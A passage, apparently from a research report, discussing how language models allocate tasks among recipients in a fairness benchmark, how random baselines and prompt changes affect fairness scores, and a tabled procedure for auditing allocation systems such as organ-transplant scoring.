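Trading fairness for output can't fully explain GPT-5-High's record, because it was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3-0324. In the study, models with high chatbot rankings relied more on the ability ratings they saw at the start and less on how recipients performed. That reliance reflects a mistaken belief about the recipients rather than a preference for output.

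How fair an allocator looks also depends on the pool of tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same recipients did best throughout. If different recipients had been best at different tasks, an allocator that optimized only for efficiency would have spread the tasks more widely and looked fairer.

The fairness score also depends on the number of rounds and recipients, so a score of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless both are known. Random choice favours no recipient, but some get more tasks than others by luck, and these differences shrink relative to the total as rounds accumulate. With 12 recipients, random choice would score about 0.65 after 25 rounds, 0.82 after 100 and 0.94 after 1,000. With 50 recipients and 100 rounds, it would score about 0.62, slightly below Kimi's score in the benchmark.

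Timing and memory could also matter. The models assigned one task at a time and saw only the three most recent rounds of history. A model that aimed for equal shares might have come closer to them with a longer memory or by assigning 12 tasks together. The main experiments kept the pool, timing and memory fixed, so they can't show whether the utilitarian orientation would persist if any of them changed.

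Changing the instructions had large effects on fairness. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence lowered its fairness score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality raised its score by 0.23, to about 0.72, higher than any model scored under the standard instructions. The results describe a model together with its prompt, memory and recipients, so an organisation that changed any of these would need to test the model again.

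### An audit procedure

An auditor can start with records that are easy to get and ask for more as the claims become stronger.

| Records to demand | Comparison to run | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals, departures and units received, by group | Shares served, waits and deaths | Realized priority, for that pool and period |
| Everyone considered for each unit, their attributes, and anyone a filter removed | Fit a choice model and test it on later decisions | The relative weights that best describe the choices |
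| Estimates of how much each candidate would gain | Fit the model again with benefits included | Whether a group has priority beyond its expected benefit |
| Decisions made under different supply, arrivals or horizons | Fit each period separately | Whether the weights are stable. If they move, foresight, new forecasts or a poor model may be the reason |
| The forecasts, potentials and instructions in use at the time | Compare them with the fitted weights | Whether an apparent preference came from a belief about the future |
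| The system itself, or an exact copy | Run it on invented pools, changing one thing at a time | How it responds to conditions missing from the record |

Access to the system is the most valuable of these. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that more observation could resolve.

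For the tie-breaking rule, the auditor would need only one well-chosen pool to tell the two sets of weights apart, such as the earlier choice between a pair of patients ranked 1 and 8 and a pair ranked 2 and 3, where they select different matchings. For a lottery, the auditor would need about 200 draws between one A member and one B member to distinguish a weight of 2 from a weight of 1.33.

The auditor can give a forward-looking system the same two patients but different forecasts of future organs. For a language model, the auditor can vary the number of recipients and rounds, the memory length, and whether tasks arrive one at a time or in batches. Running a random allocator under each set of conditions shows how much of the measured inequality is due to chance.

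The auditor may still have no clear standard to compare the results with. Dale and colleagues point out that the US liver score puts the most urgent patients first, while one of the kidney scores favours those expected to live longest after a transplant. They add that a single score may combine several conflicting aims. If a programme has never said how it ranks those aims, an auditor can measure the weights it applies but can't determine whether they are the right ones.
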